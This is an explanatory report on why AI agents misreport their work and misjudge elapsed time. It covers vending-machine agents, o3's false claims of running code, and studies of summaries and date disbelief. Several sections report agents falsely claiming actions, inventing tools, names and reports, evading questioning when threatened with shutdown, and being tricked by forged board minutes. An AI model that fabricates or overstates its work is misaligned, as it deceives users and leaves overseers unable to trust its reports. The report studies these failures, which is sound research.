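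Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the agent in their newsroom, did something similar with documents. *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything* quotes the *Journal*'s Joanna Stern, who describes how a colleague showed Claudius forged board minutes suspending Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. The agent accepted them. In these cases it mistakenly trusted what people told it, and an investigator can trace the false belief to a particular message or file, but nobody had told Claudius about Sarah.

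By 2026 the two agents were dividing the work more cleanly, which the founders attribute to newer models. Claudius could still act on outdated information. In one recent case, Seymour told it not to buy an item because Seymour would handle the purchase. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time, so it placed the order and reported this directly below Seymour's message.

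## April to August 2025: agents that report actions they never took

In spring 2025, the AI research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). The report describes how an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that writes a chain of thought before it answers, frequently told users about work it had never done. The model claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and it defended the claim when users questioned it.

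### The code that o3 could not run

The Transluce researchers first questioned the model themselves. They then had a second language model play the user in many more conversations, and searched the transcripts for false claims of tool use.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large prime number and then asked how it knew the number was prime. o3 said it had tested the number with a program, but the number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying error and said the real prime was lost because it had closed the program. In another conversation, o3 said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT, though it did not claim to be a person.

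The researchers suggest that rewarding only correct final answers in training may teach a model to guess, since saying "I don't know" gets no reward. They also think pretending to run code may help a model reach the right answer on some training tasks, then confuse it on others.

Their other suggestion is that o3 may make these claims because it can no longer see its earlier reasoning. Its chain of thought might show that it simply picked a number that looked prime, but the software removes that text before the next turn. If the user then asks where the number came from, the model has the request, its answer and the new question, but no record of the guess. It has to infer what it probably did, and since someone who confidently supplies a large prime has usually used a program, it may say that it used one too.

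The missing reasoning explains the later excuses better than it explains a false claim in the first reply, because the model still has its reasoning for that reply in the context window while writing it. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models more often made false claims of having used a code tool than its GPT models did. The missing reasoning could account for this difference, but reasoning models also go through more of the training that might reward guessing. Running the same conversations with the old reasoning left in would distinguish between these two explanations.

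OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders used in training that rewarded attempts for looking successful, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

### The purchasing tool that did not exist

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put six models in charge of its real vending machines, which served more than 500 people. The agents sometimes gave customers false information, for instance about the status of a special order. Andon Labs considers most of this unintentional. The correct information may have dropped out of the context window, or the agent may have forgotten to check with a tool. The agents usually apologised when someone objected. But the company warns that "Deception can be hard to tell from hallucination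 and forgetfulness", and it describes several cases that looked more deliberate.

In one of them, an employee named Axel asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon without a visible browser window. The agent described an internal script that did not exist. It said the script logged into the company's account, filled the cart and stopped at the last page so that a person could approve the purchase.

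Axel said he did not think the agent had this tool and asked whether it was lying. The agent replied that it did not mean to deceive him, and that the script was missing from the visible tool list because it ran on a separate server. Axel then asked for the script's name and inputs. The agent called it "amz_cart_stager" and listed five inputs, including quantity and delivery speed. It added that the checkout link expired after 15 minutes.

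Finally, Axel threatened to replace the model, monitor it intensely or shut the system down, and asked whether it was completely sure that it had the tool. The agent did not answer. It promised to stop filling carts in advance "unless you re-enable that workflow", and asked for someone to buy an Apple Watch.

A lost record doesn't explain this answer well, because the agent referred to its list of tools. It could still have been reconstructing a likely process. Axel's first question assumed that the agent was already using Amazon this way, and a person did have to complete each purchase, so a script that stopped before the last click would have suited the business. The agent's excuse about a separate server also explained away the evidence that could have exposed the story, much as o3's excuse about a closed program did. That makes the answer look evasive, but Andon Labs quotes no reasoning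 from the exchange that would show what the model believed.

Whatever the cause, the promise left a record of a named tool that the company had apparently switched off and could switch on again.

### What the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows

Andon Labs quotes the reasoning of another agent, which ran on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. An employee named Lukas asked it who made sure prices were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles, none of which existed. Lukas then asked for the names.

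In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no names to give. It considered "internal placeholder names", told itself not to fabricate real ones, and then chose four names. Its reply presented them as the team members' names, without calling them placeholders.

Lukas also asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent reasoned that it did not have the file and had no tool for fetching it. It continued: "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." It then told Lukas that it had emailed him the report, gave him an invented link and summarised an inspection of 31 July 2025 that it said had found no fire hazards.

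This is much stronger evidence of knowing fabrication than the cart tool case, because the agent wrote that it could not do something and then reported having done it. Its reasoning is muddled, and at one point it treats a made-up summary as a safe way to comply, so it may not have had a settled plan to deceive. But it did not mistake the email for something it remembered.

The invented pricing team is harder to judge. The agent had described the team in an earlier message. If Andon Labs removed the reasoning behind that message, as OpenAI advises for this model, the agent could see the description but not how it had produced that description. It may have believed the team existed while knowing that it was making up the names.

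### Telling a lost record from a lie

If an agent makes a false report because it has lost a record, restoring the missing text should stop the error. An apology from the agent is weaker evidence of the cause than this test. Andon Labs found that all its agents were eager to please, and such an agent may apologise whether it forgot, guessed or lied.

An agent can also give a plausible reconstruction of something that was never recorded, such as where o3's number came from. An investigator could test for this by restarting the conversation many times from the user's question. An agent reading from a record should give the same details each time, whereas one making them up might name a different laptop or tool. This test would not show whether the agent knew it was making them up.

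To show that a false report was deliberate, an investigator needs evidence that the model had the correct information and took account of it. Halstead and Westover found that when o3-mini claimed to have done something beyond its abilities, its reasoning often revealed an intention to deceive. If the reasoning contains no such statement, an investigator can show the agent the true record and see whether its report changes. In the 2026 paper *The Agent Knew*, researchers gave agents the true activity log and the misreports persisted, which counts against a lost record as the cause. However, an agent may have a record and fail to use it.

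### How often agents misreport their work

Several groups have since measured false reports by comparing what an agent said with what it did. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave 11 models tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. The agents typically guessed results, switched to other sources or created the missing files themselves, without telling the user. Telling the agents not to do this helped only a little.

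How often agents falsely claim success depends heavily on the setting. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that in simulated customer-service tasks, agents did so in 45–48% of failures where only the agent could act on the system, compared with 3% in a telecom setting where the customer could act on it too. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work.

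Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents misreport work they could have finished. They asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit in each model's context window, such as a company's billing code or a collection of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with the agent claiming to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% the agent did not mention the unopened files. The rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks partly to bring out this behaviour, and simpler tasks did not reliably produce it.

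The agents' logs of which files they had opened were available in context, so a full context window does not explain the false claims. Helper agents could have misled some agents that had handed them part of the review, but nearly all incomplete reviews by the GPT models were still misleading when the researchers prohibited helpers.

These agents may not have been lying either. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if training tasks were easy enough that a model always finished them, it could have learned to claim completion without learning to check it. They also consider OpenAI's explanation for o3, which is that graders reward convincing reports. The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had begun rewarding honest admissions of failure, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

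*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against the logs, and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Many of these claims are not false memories. In one case, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and said this would ensure that they existed. The agent had made the change, but was wrong about its effect, because the code discarded every instruction it was meant to run.

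Yang and colleagues sorted such claims into types using a separate set of cases in which a user objected and the agent admitted the problem. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the claims in that set. The method leaves out agents that never admit the problem, so it would have missed the GPT-5 agent with its cart tool.

### What summaries do to an agent's record

None of these figures isolates the effect of losing text, but experiments that replace an agent's history with a summary come closer. In the 2026 study *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, researchers stopped agents just before the end of a task and sampled the next action 24 times each with the full history and with a summary. With the summary, agents were worse at recognising that they had already finished, and more often kept working or added something unnecessary.

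In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how shortening an agent's history affects its success on whole tasks. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, had 12 models cut the history to about a tenth of its length partway through, and let the agent continue. The average success rate was 56.7%. Some of the drop from 100% may be chance, since an agent that succeeds three times can fail on the fourth, and the agents got no extra steps to recover lost information. Agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of steps when a summary left out progress, and to stop too early when it presented a tentative finding as settled.

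The losses were smaller where the agent's environment kept a record of its work. In programming tasks, agents did better when the summary came late, because much of the work was already saved in files. In web research, a late summary did more damage because the evidence existed mainly in the context window.

Summaries also add things that never happened. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) checked 26,881 summary entries and found no source for up to 17.9% of them. Exact details such as identifiers were mostly accurate, but 67.7% of the unfinished tasks had no source. Most of the unsupported entries were therefore invented plans rather than invented memories. These entries still affect what the agent does, because the agent cannot tell which entries came from its tools and which the summarising model inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure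 followed a summary entry.

An agent can even follow its own false note over a correct instruction that is still in view. *Honest Lying*, a 2026 paper, examines agents that write reflections after failed attempts at simulated household tasks. One agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but its notes after the first attempt described a task with a tomato and a microwave. It pursued that task for 14 attempts, although it received the correct instructions each time.

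In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) traced a similar error to a single sentence. A manager had approved an action and later withdrawn the approval, but the agent's summary still said he had approved it. The agent took the forbidden action in two of four restarts from that summary, but never when neutral filler replaced the sentence. Such false approvals appeared in only 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries from the two small models Chu tested on new tasks.

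Chu also cites an OpenAI report on summaries that two of its models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data without saying so in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's. If an agent follows such an instruction and a later summary keeps only the invented figure, the agent could report that figure in its next session with no record that it was invented.

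## October 2025 onward: tests of whether agents notice elapsed time

An accurate record can still mislead an agent if the world has changed since then. To allow for that, the agent has to know how much time has passed and what difference it makes. From October 2025, several research groups tested models on both.

Without timestamps, a model cannot tell a one-minute pause from a one-month pause. It can tell which words came first, but Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoState* that a position in the text does not measure time. A thousand words might be one second of a program's output or a week of occasional messages.

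### TicToc: when to check again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset about deciding when to repeat a tool call. An agent looks something up with a tool, and some time later the user asks a follow-up question. The agent can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. The better choice depends on how old the result is and how fast that kind of information changes.

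The researchers chose 76 scenarios. In 29, the information hardly changes (airport codes), in 25 it changes now and then (parcel tracking), and in 22 it can change within seconds or minutes (a stock market's list of orders). They wrote four example conversations for each scenario and had GPT-4o generate more. The user may repeat a question, ask the agent to compare two earlier results, retry a failed booking, or ask whether a successful one still holds. GPT-4.1 removed poor conversations, the researchers inspected the rest by hand, and 1,864 remained.

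They then made three copies of each conversation, identical except for the length of the gap before the last question. The gaps averaged three minutes, three hours and three days for parcel tracking; three seconds, three minutes and three hours for stock orders; and three minutes, three days and three months for airport codes.

Students and paid online workers saw the timestamps and chose what the agent should do, on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). Each of the 5,592 copies received at least five ratings. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 copies with a clear preference, and report that raters favoured a tool call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904. The paper's cut-offs for the two groups run the wrong way for its own scale, so these counts may be swapped. That would not affect the main score, which gives both groups equal weight:

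score = ½ × (share of tool calls where raters wanted one + share of direct answers where raters wanted one)

Random guessing scores 50%. So does a model that always calls the tool, or one that never does.

In an invented example, the parcel tracker reports at 10 a.m. on a Monday that a parcel is in transit and due on Wednesday. The user's last question is whether it will arrive before a trip on Friday. If the question comes three minutes after the report, all five raters might choose a direct answer, for a mean of 0. After three hours, they might split 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, for a mean of 1.6, and the researchers would drop that copy as unclear. After three days, it is Thursday and the parcel should already have come, so all five might want a new check, for a mean of 3.

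Without timestamps, the three-minute and three-day copies contain the same text. A model that makes the same decision each time gets one right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on this scenario. It can score above 50% across the whole dataset only by using general knowledge, for instance that stock prices need checking more often than airport codes.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, the models performed about as well as random guessing. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

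An earlier version of the paper, covering 12 models and fewer scenarios, helps explain the small gain. Timestamps made every model call tools more often, including where raters thought a call was unnecessary. Suppose a model's rate of tool calls rises from 70% to 80% where a check is needed and from 50% to 60% where it is not. Its score stays at 60%. The model is less likely to rely on stale information, such as the old stock check Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on in Vending-Bench, but it wastes more time and money on needless checks. Three of the smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B, scored worse with timestamps.

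Trouble subtracting times does not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers added the length of the gap to each message, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better, and the rest gained at most 4%. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were similar. They may be judging elapsed time by the amount of text, which would be unreliable for an agent that writes thousands of words in an hour and then waits all weekend.

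In the earlier version, a general instruction to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples, such as not rechecking a ski resort's snow report after a few minutes, helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one. They required a larger margin between the two responses when raters agreed more strongly, setting it to the distance of the mean rating from 1.5. The parcel question would therefore have a margin of 1.5 after three days and 0.1 after three hours. They trained five small models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, and all five improved greatly. Models can therefore learn to use timestamps, at least in new scenarios built to the same pattern. They learn when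 people would want a check, which may differ from when the information has changed.

### Negotiating against a deadline

In January 2026, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar of the University of Pennsylvania tested a case where ignoring the time has immediate consequences. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, one as the employer and one as the candidate. They had to agree on seven points, such as salary and start date, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Some pairs were told only the total limit, at the start, while others also saw the remaining time at every turn, for example "137 seconds left".

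Most of the elapsed time was simulated. The software counted each message as taking as long as it would to speak at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this. A typical 93-word message took about 37 seconds, so a 240-second negotiation had room for about six. An agent that knew only the total time could therefore have estimated how much remained by counting words, but an agent's text contains no such clue about an overnight wait.

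GPT-5.1-chat-latest, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and 97 of 300 with it. The gain was largest at 360 seconds, where the deal rate rose from 11% to 56%. Offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but agents with the countdown accepted them more often.

The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was five to nine messages instead of an amount of time. Agents under the time limits exchanged about seven messages on average, so they had enough turns to reach a deal.

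In a further test, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a repeated line telling the agents that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency. The agents made more deals with this line than with the countdown, even though it didn't include the time remaining. They seem to have needed a prompt to change their strategy at least as much as they needed to know how much time was left.

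In May 2026 the researchers told agents to estimate the elapsed time themselves before each message. GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached with a countdown in the same batch. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 43.3% to 55.7%, but reached 70.3% with a countdown. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped the first two models a little but didn't help GPT-5 mini.

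Results also varied in the main experiment, where only five of ten model configurations improved by a statistically significant amount with the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off never reached a deal in either condition, so its results are not evidence about its sense of time. The study had no human participants, and some people might also run out of time if they were told the limit only once.

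### Returning to a conversation after the appointment has passed

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) more clearly separates knowing the date from using it. The researchers wrote conversations in Chinese in which a user had arranged an appointment, such as a health check, a visa interview or a thesis defence. The agent's notes held the date, a list of preparations and an earlier plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. The user later returned and asked how to spend the evening. The researchers kept the question and notes the same but set the agent's clock to before the appointment, or to 30 or 120 days after it.

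In one case, a user had a health check due on 6 May 2026. The first conversation took place on 1 March, and the user came back on 5 June. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, called its clock tool and reasoned that the appointment had been a month earlier, but still told the user to write down the 6 May appointment time, check the documents and go to bed early. A newer version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got the same clock reading and asked which upcoming event the user wanted to plan for.

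Some models often recognized that an appointment's date had passed but still answered as if it were upcoming. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers from four models that had received the current date after the appointment and whose reasoning was visible. The reasoning stated that the date had passed in 342 of them, but 116 of those 342 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. All but five of the 116 came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and none came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, since these models all handled simple date questions almost perfectly. Other language models scored the answers, and two of them agreed on this point in 366 of 379 cases.

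The way the date reached the five models in the study made a large difference:

| What the agent received after the appointment date | Answers that treated the appointment as upcoming |
|---|---|
| A clock tool it could call | 73 of 124 |
| The current date in the user's question | 32 of 132 |
| A clock reading already in the conversation | 48 of 188 |
| A note comparing the dates and stating that the appointment had passed | 0 of 189 |

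The model qwen3-vl-plus failed mainly because it didn't have the date. It never called the clock after the appointment had passed, and 25 of its 26 answers were outdated. When the question included the date, only 2 of 28 answers were outdated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost always called the clock, so it usually had the date but failed to use it.

Su and colleagues identify working out how the dates relate as the main bottleneck. That fits the success of the note, but it fits the models' reasoning less well, because they had usually worked out the relation already, often without it changing their answers as the note did. The note may have been harder to ignore than a clock reading, or the old plan may have shaped the answer regardless of the reasoning.

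When the researchers placed a clock reading in the conversation, more answers treated the appointment as upcoming after an absence of 120 days (30 of 93) than after one of 30 days (18 of 93).

Correcting the date could also lead the agent to assume that the user had attended the appointment, although the records did not show whether this was true. It might, for example, congratulate the user on finishing the health check. When the agent had a note that the date had passed, 102 of 189 answers contained words associated with a completed event. This is an upper estimate of the error, because the word search also caught cautious phrases.

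### Supplying elapsed time outside the text

In August 2026, Siavoshian and colleagues reported an attempt to give a model the elapsed time without writing it in the prompt. They converted the number of seconds into a set of values and fed these directly into the internal calculations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. They trained added components to use the values when choosing between actions, such as reusing a saved file or fetching it again.

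The trained model chose correctly 93.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when the researchers set the elapsed time to zero, and to 33.2% when they substituted the time from a different example. After a substitution, the model usually chose the action that would have been right for the substituted time, so it was clearly using the number it received, and a wrong clock would mislead it in the same way.

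After training, the model scored even higher with an ordinary timestamp in the text, at 98.9%. Without training, it scored 37.3% with no timestamp and 37.4% with one. As with TicToc's preference training, the gain came from teaching the model how to use the time. The hidden channel also worked poorly, with 50.7% accuracy, on one type of task, waiting for a usage limit to reset, which had appeared in training only in combination with other tasks.

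### From short conversations to long runs

These studies mostly use short, constructed exchanges. The negotiations averaged 471 words, far too few to fill a context window, so the failures do not depend on lost text. An agent on a long run could make the same mistakes while its record was still complete. It might also have more chances to correct them, because new emails and tool results can contradict an old plan. None of the four studies shows how often an agent would notice such a contradiction.

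The pause study comes closest to the situation of a restarted agent, because the model receives old notes that were accurate when written. In the late delivery example, an agent with a clock would know that it is Saturday. It might even reason that the due date has passed and still follow the note's plan to wait for the goods. This differs from refusing to believe the current year, because the model accepts the date.

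A few tests involve longer waits or longer tasks. *SentinelBench* (2026) has agents wait for an event and respond to it. When the wait could last up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of 100 tasks using a tool called "wait_for" and 56 using one called "sleep". The median cost per task was $0.48 with "wait_for" and $4.65 with "sleep". If the names describe the tools accurately, the agent did better when software watched for the event than when it had to decide how long to pause before checking again.

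In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, programming agents had to guess, before starting a task, how many minutes it would take. Claude Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 for 17.5, although the two models generate text at fairly similar speeds. This difference alone does not show that either agent misjudged the time, since one may test its work more thoroughly. *AgentTime* (2026) examines the question more broadly, with 222 tasks, requested durations and a clock that agents can call.

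The large difference between two versions of DeepSeek's model suggests that an agent can avoid these errors without an internal clock. For models that still make them, developers can have the scaffold compare the dates and state the result, as Su and colleagues did. This is easy for a delivery with a recorded due date but harder for an agent's own notes, where a plan such as "try again tomorrow" may carry no date.

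## November 2025 onward: models that refuse to believe the current year

DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted its clock reading and still planned for an appointment that had passed. Other models reject the date, even with good evidence for it. In the best-known case, on 17 November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, could not convince an early copy of Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Google released the model the next day.

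Karpathy described the exchange in a post on X, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model. Gemini 3 "kept inventing reasons" why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it accused him of making them with generative AI. It described supposed signs that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and cited tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as evidence that they were fake too.

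Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. When he turned it on, the model looked up the date and the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for accusing him.

The thumbnails and encyclopedia entries were genuine, so the model must have decided they were false before it described ordinary details as signs of forgery. It invented these explanations, much as the Bing chatbot did when it suggested that a user's phone was faulty. They concerned the user's motives, and the model made no false claim about what it was.

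Some suspicion was reasonable, since all the evidence came from one person and people can forge screenshots. But the model also had reason to think the year was 2025. BusinessGhana reports that the model's training data apparently ended in 2024. Developers need months to turn training data into a finished product, so a conversation with such a model probably takes place in 2025 or later. It was much more likely that the year was 2025 than that someone had forged a set of articles, images and encyclopedia entries.

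Karpathy suspected that he had an earlier version of the model with "a stale system prompt", meaning out-of-date instructions. If those instructions contained an old date, the model made the more ordinary mistake of following its developer's date over the user's. A single conversation can't show whether the instructions or the training data caused the error.

### Why a model's guess of the year runs early

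Without a date in its input, a model has to guess the date from its training data. News reports about a month appear at once, but research papers, court rulings and passing mentions follow for years. A model whose data end in December 2024 may have seen four years of writing about December 2020, but only a few weeks of writing about December 2024. Because its data contain little about the final months, the model may guess a date before them.

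Research on what models know about recent events fits this account. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' accuracy on some questions peaked for 2015 or 2017 and then fell for the years up to 2020, perhaps because newer facts were still too rare in the data. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a clear drop in accuracy for events closer to the cutoff. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which tested models on questions about daily news, found only a small drop over the four months before the cutoff, about 0.01% a month for GPT-3.5 and 0.06% for Llama-3-8B.

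Recently collected text can also be older than it looks. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested which monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023, each model predicted best. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model predicted versions from 2019 best. One reason is that new copies of the web still contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles.

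van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the guess itself. They gave models fragments such as "In 2022 there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). This gives an implied current year:

implied year = the first year for which P(past verb) < P(present or future verb)

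If a model favours "were" after "In 2021 there" but "are" after "In 2022 there", its implied year is 2022. The researchers tested 13 base models, which have been trained on large collections of text but not yet trained to act as assistants. The implied year was one or two years before the cutoff year for eight models, the same as the cutoff year for four, and a year after it for one.

When the researchers asked for the current year outright, the guesses were much earlier. Two OLMo 2 base models, trained on data up to 2023, gave 2011 and 2016 on average, and the smaller one's answers varied widely with the wording. Both consistently gave 2023 after supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example prompts and answers. The years in those examples largely determined the answer. The smaller model gave 2223 when van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every four-digit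 number in the examples, and 2021 when they removed all examples containing such numbers.

The error grows the longer a model is in use. For example, a model whose training data run to the end of December 2024 might place the present at the end of June 2024 because data from the last months are thin. If someone uses it at the end of February 2026, its guess is 20 months early. Thin data account for six of those months, and the other 14 have passed since the cutoff. A model that estimated its cutoff correctly would still have to add those 14 months.

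Guessing too early a date does little harm if the model drops the guess when a user, a clock or a news report supplies the correct date. Date disbelief is the refusal to drop it, and sparse training data doesn't explain that refusal.

### Current news treated as fiction

In February 2026, a user who relied on several AI models at work read Gemini 3's reasoning on questions about current events. The resulting post, *Gemini's hypothetical present*, reports that the model could search the web but often did not believe what it found.

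When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but it wrote in its reasoning that the search results were from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation about the future, although both existed. In another case, it concluded that its search results were simulated and that it was being tested, and it took the 2026 date in its prompt as evidence for this.

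When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered several explanations, including a wrong system clock and a fictional setting. It decided that the user wanted a forecast presented as current news.

The user reports that Gemini 3 nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so its disbelief mainly wasted time and computing. Someone reading only the answers could easily have missed it. The disbelief could also cause errors, since a model that treats its task as forecasting may report a scheduled event as one that has already happened.

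Users had noticed similar behaviour in the previous version, Gemini 2.5. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted the model's comments on a long document. The model gave the current date as 3 April 2025, but objected that the document cited web pages accessed on 1 April 2025 and described fires in January 2025, treating both earlier dates as in the future.

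van Adrichem and colleagues found a possible parallel in how models respond to a date in their instructions. They trained a small OLMo 2 model with a line stating the current year, then changed the year in that line. Across 351 different years, the model gave the new year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but its choice of verbs implied that year in only 1.7%. A model may therefore repeat the date it is given while other parts of its output still follow its training data. This is only suggestive, because choosing a verb is far simpler than reviewing a document, and the largest Qwen model they tested matched on verbs for 53.3% of the years.

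A user in another thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, showed the model a security camera picture, and the model replied that the year on it was wrong. The user played along and eventually convinced the model that the user was from the future. The model still believed that it was living in April 2024, but now thought it was somehow receiving information from 2025.

*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a report from 2026, describes a user converting a website with Antigravity, Google's software for running programming agents. The agent offered to add references on a war, but none of the links worked. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. An agent that believes an event has not happened might well invent sources for it, but this agent explained itself only afterwards and could have made up the explanation too. The ordinary Gemini app gave the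 same user several working links.

### Tracing the disbelief to training answers

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported an attempt to find the source of the habit. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples were a natural place to look, because an earlier post from the same team, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, had found that Gemini models whose training stopped after this stage behaved much like the finished versions on a range of safety tests.

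The researchers started with a base version of Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. They also took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date disbelief. They then assembled four sets of answers to the same prompts:

- the answers in Olmo's own training data, which two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written
- answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger Google model
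- answers from Kimi K2.5
- answers from GLM 5.1

They fine-tuned a separate copy of Flash on each set. To measure date disbelief, they used 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. The score was the percentage of responses in which a language model found doubt, in either the reasoning or the summary, that the year was 2026. The score would include cases where a model doubts the date in its reasoning but answers correctly, as Gemini 3 did in the user's examples from February.

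The copy trained on Gemini's answers kept the disbelief, unlike the copy trained on Olmo's. Copies trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers differed from the Gemini copy in the same way, so the result was not due to a peculiarity of the Olmo data. Across the Gemini, Kimi and GLM answer sets, the copies' scores broadly followed those of the models that wrote the answers, but were consistently lower.

All four copies had the same base model, training cutoff and fine-tuning prompts, so differences in what they knew about 2026 from their original training data cannot explain why they behaved differently. Flash had learned the disbelief from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

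Google DeepMind then mixed the Gemini and Olmo answers at random. Disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, with no sudden jump.

To find out which answers mattered most, the researchers picked out the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. They fine-tuned four more copies of Flash, changing only what happened to these prompts and whose answers they used for the rest:

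| The 734 prompts with dates | The other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Still present |
| Removed | Olmo's answers | Still absent |

About 7% of the answers were therefore enough to produce or prevent the disbelief. Removing them had almost no effect, even though they seemed to be the source of the problem.

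This probably happened because removing the prompts left Flash with few examples of how to handle dates, so it extended habits from the remaining Gemini answers. Olmo's answers gave it examples of a different response. Google DeepMind does not know exactly what Flash learned from the remaining Gemini answers. The filter may have missed some mild doubts about the date, or Flash may have picked up a general character that tends to include such doubts.

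The researchers repeated the test with other groups of prompts, including 540 where an answer involved role-play and 2,327 where an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. None of these groups affected date disbelief more than expected. This is some evidence that the disbelief does not simply result from a general suspicion of simulations. However, 2,327 seems high for ordinary prompts, and the model that sorted the answers may have flagged many by mistake.

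Outdated years in the training answers do not seem to be enough to cause the habit either. Flash was trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which came out before 2026, so it could not have learned from them that 2026 was the present. It might have learned an old year from them, as the OLMo 2 models did from fine-tuning, but it did not learn to doubt documents from 2026.

The experiment explains how one model can pass on the disbelief, but not how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired it. If Google trained it partly on answers from earlier Gemini models, it could have inherited the habit from them, which would fit the complaints about Gemini 2.5. A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present* suggests that the disbelief could instead come from training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. Such training might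 also make a model suspicious of any surprising text its tools return. Google DeepMind did not test this idea, and it calls its results preliminary.

Models from other companies may also show date disbelief. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test comparing Google's open models Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Gemma models showed date disbelief, but "not much more than Qwen". This is weak evidence, because the commenter gave no figures and did not have the original 800 prompts.

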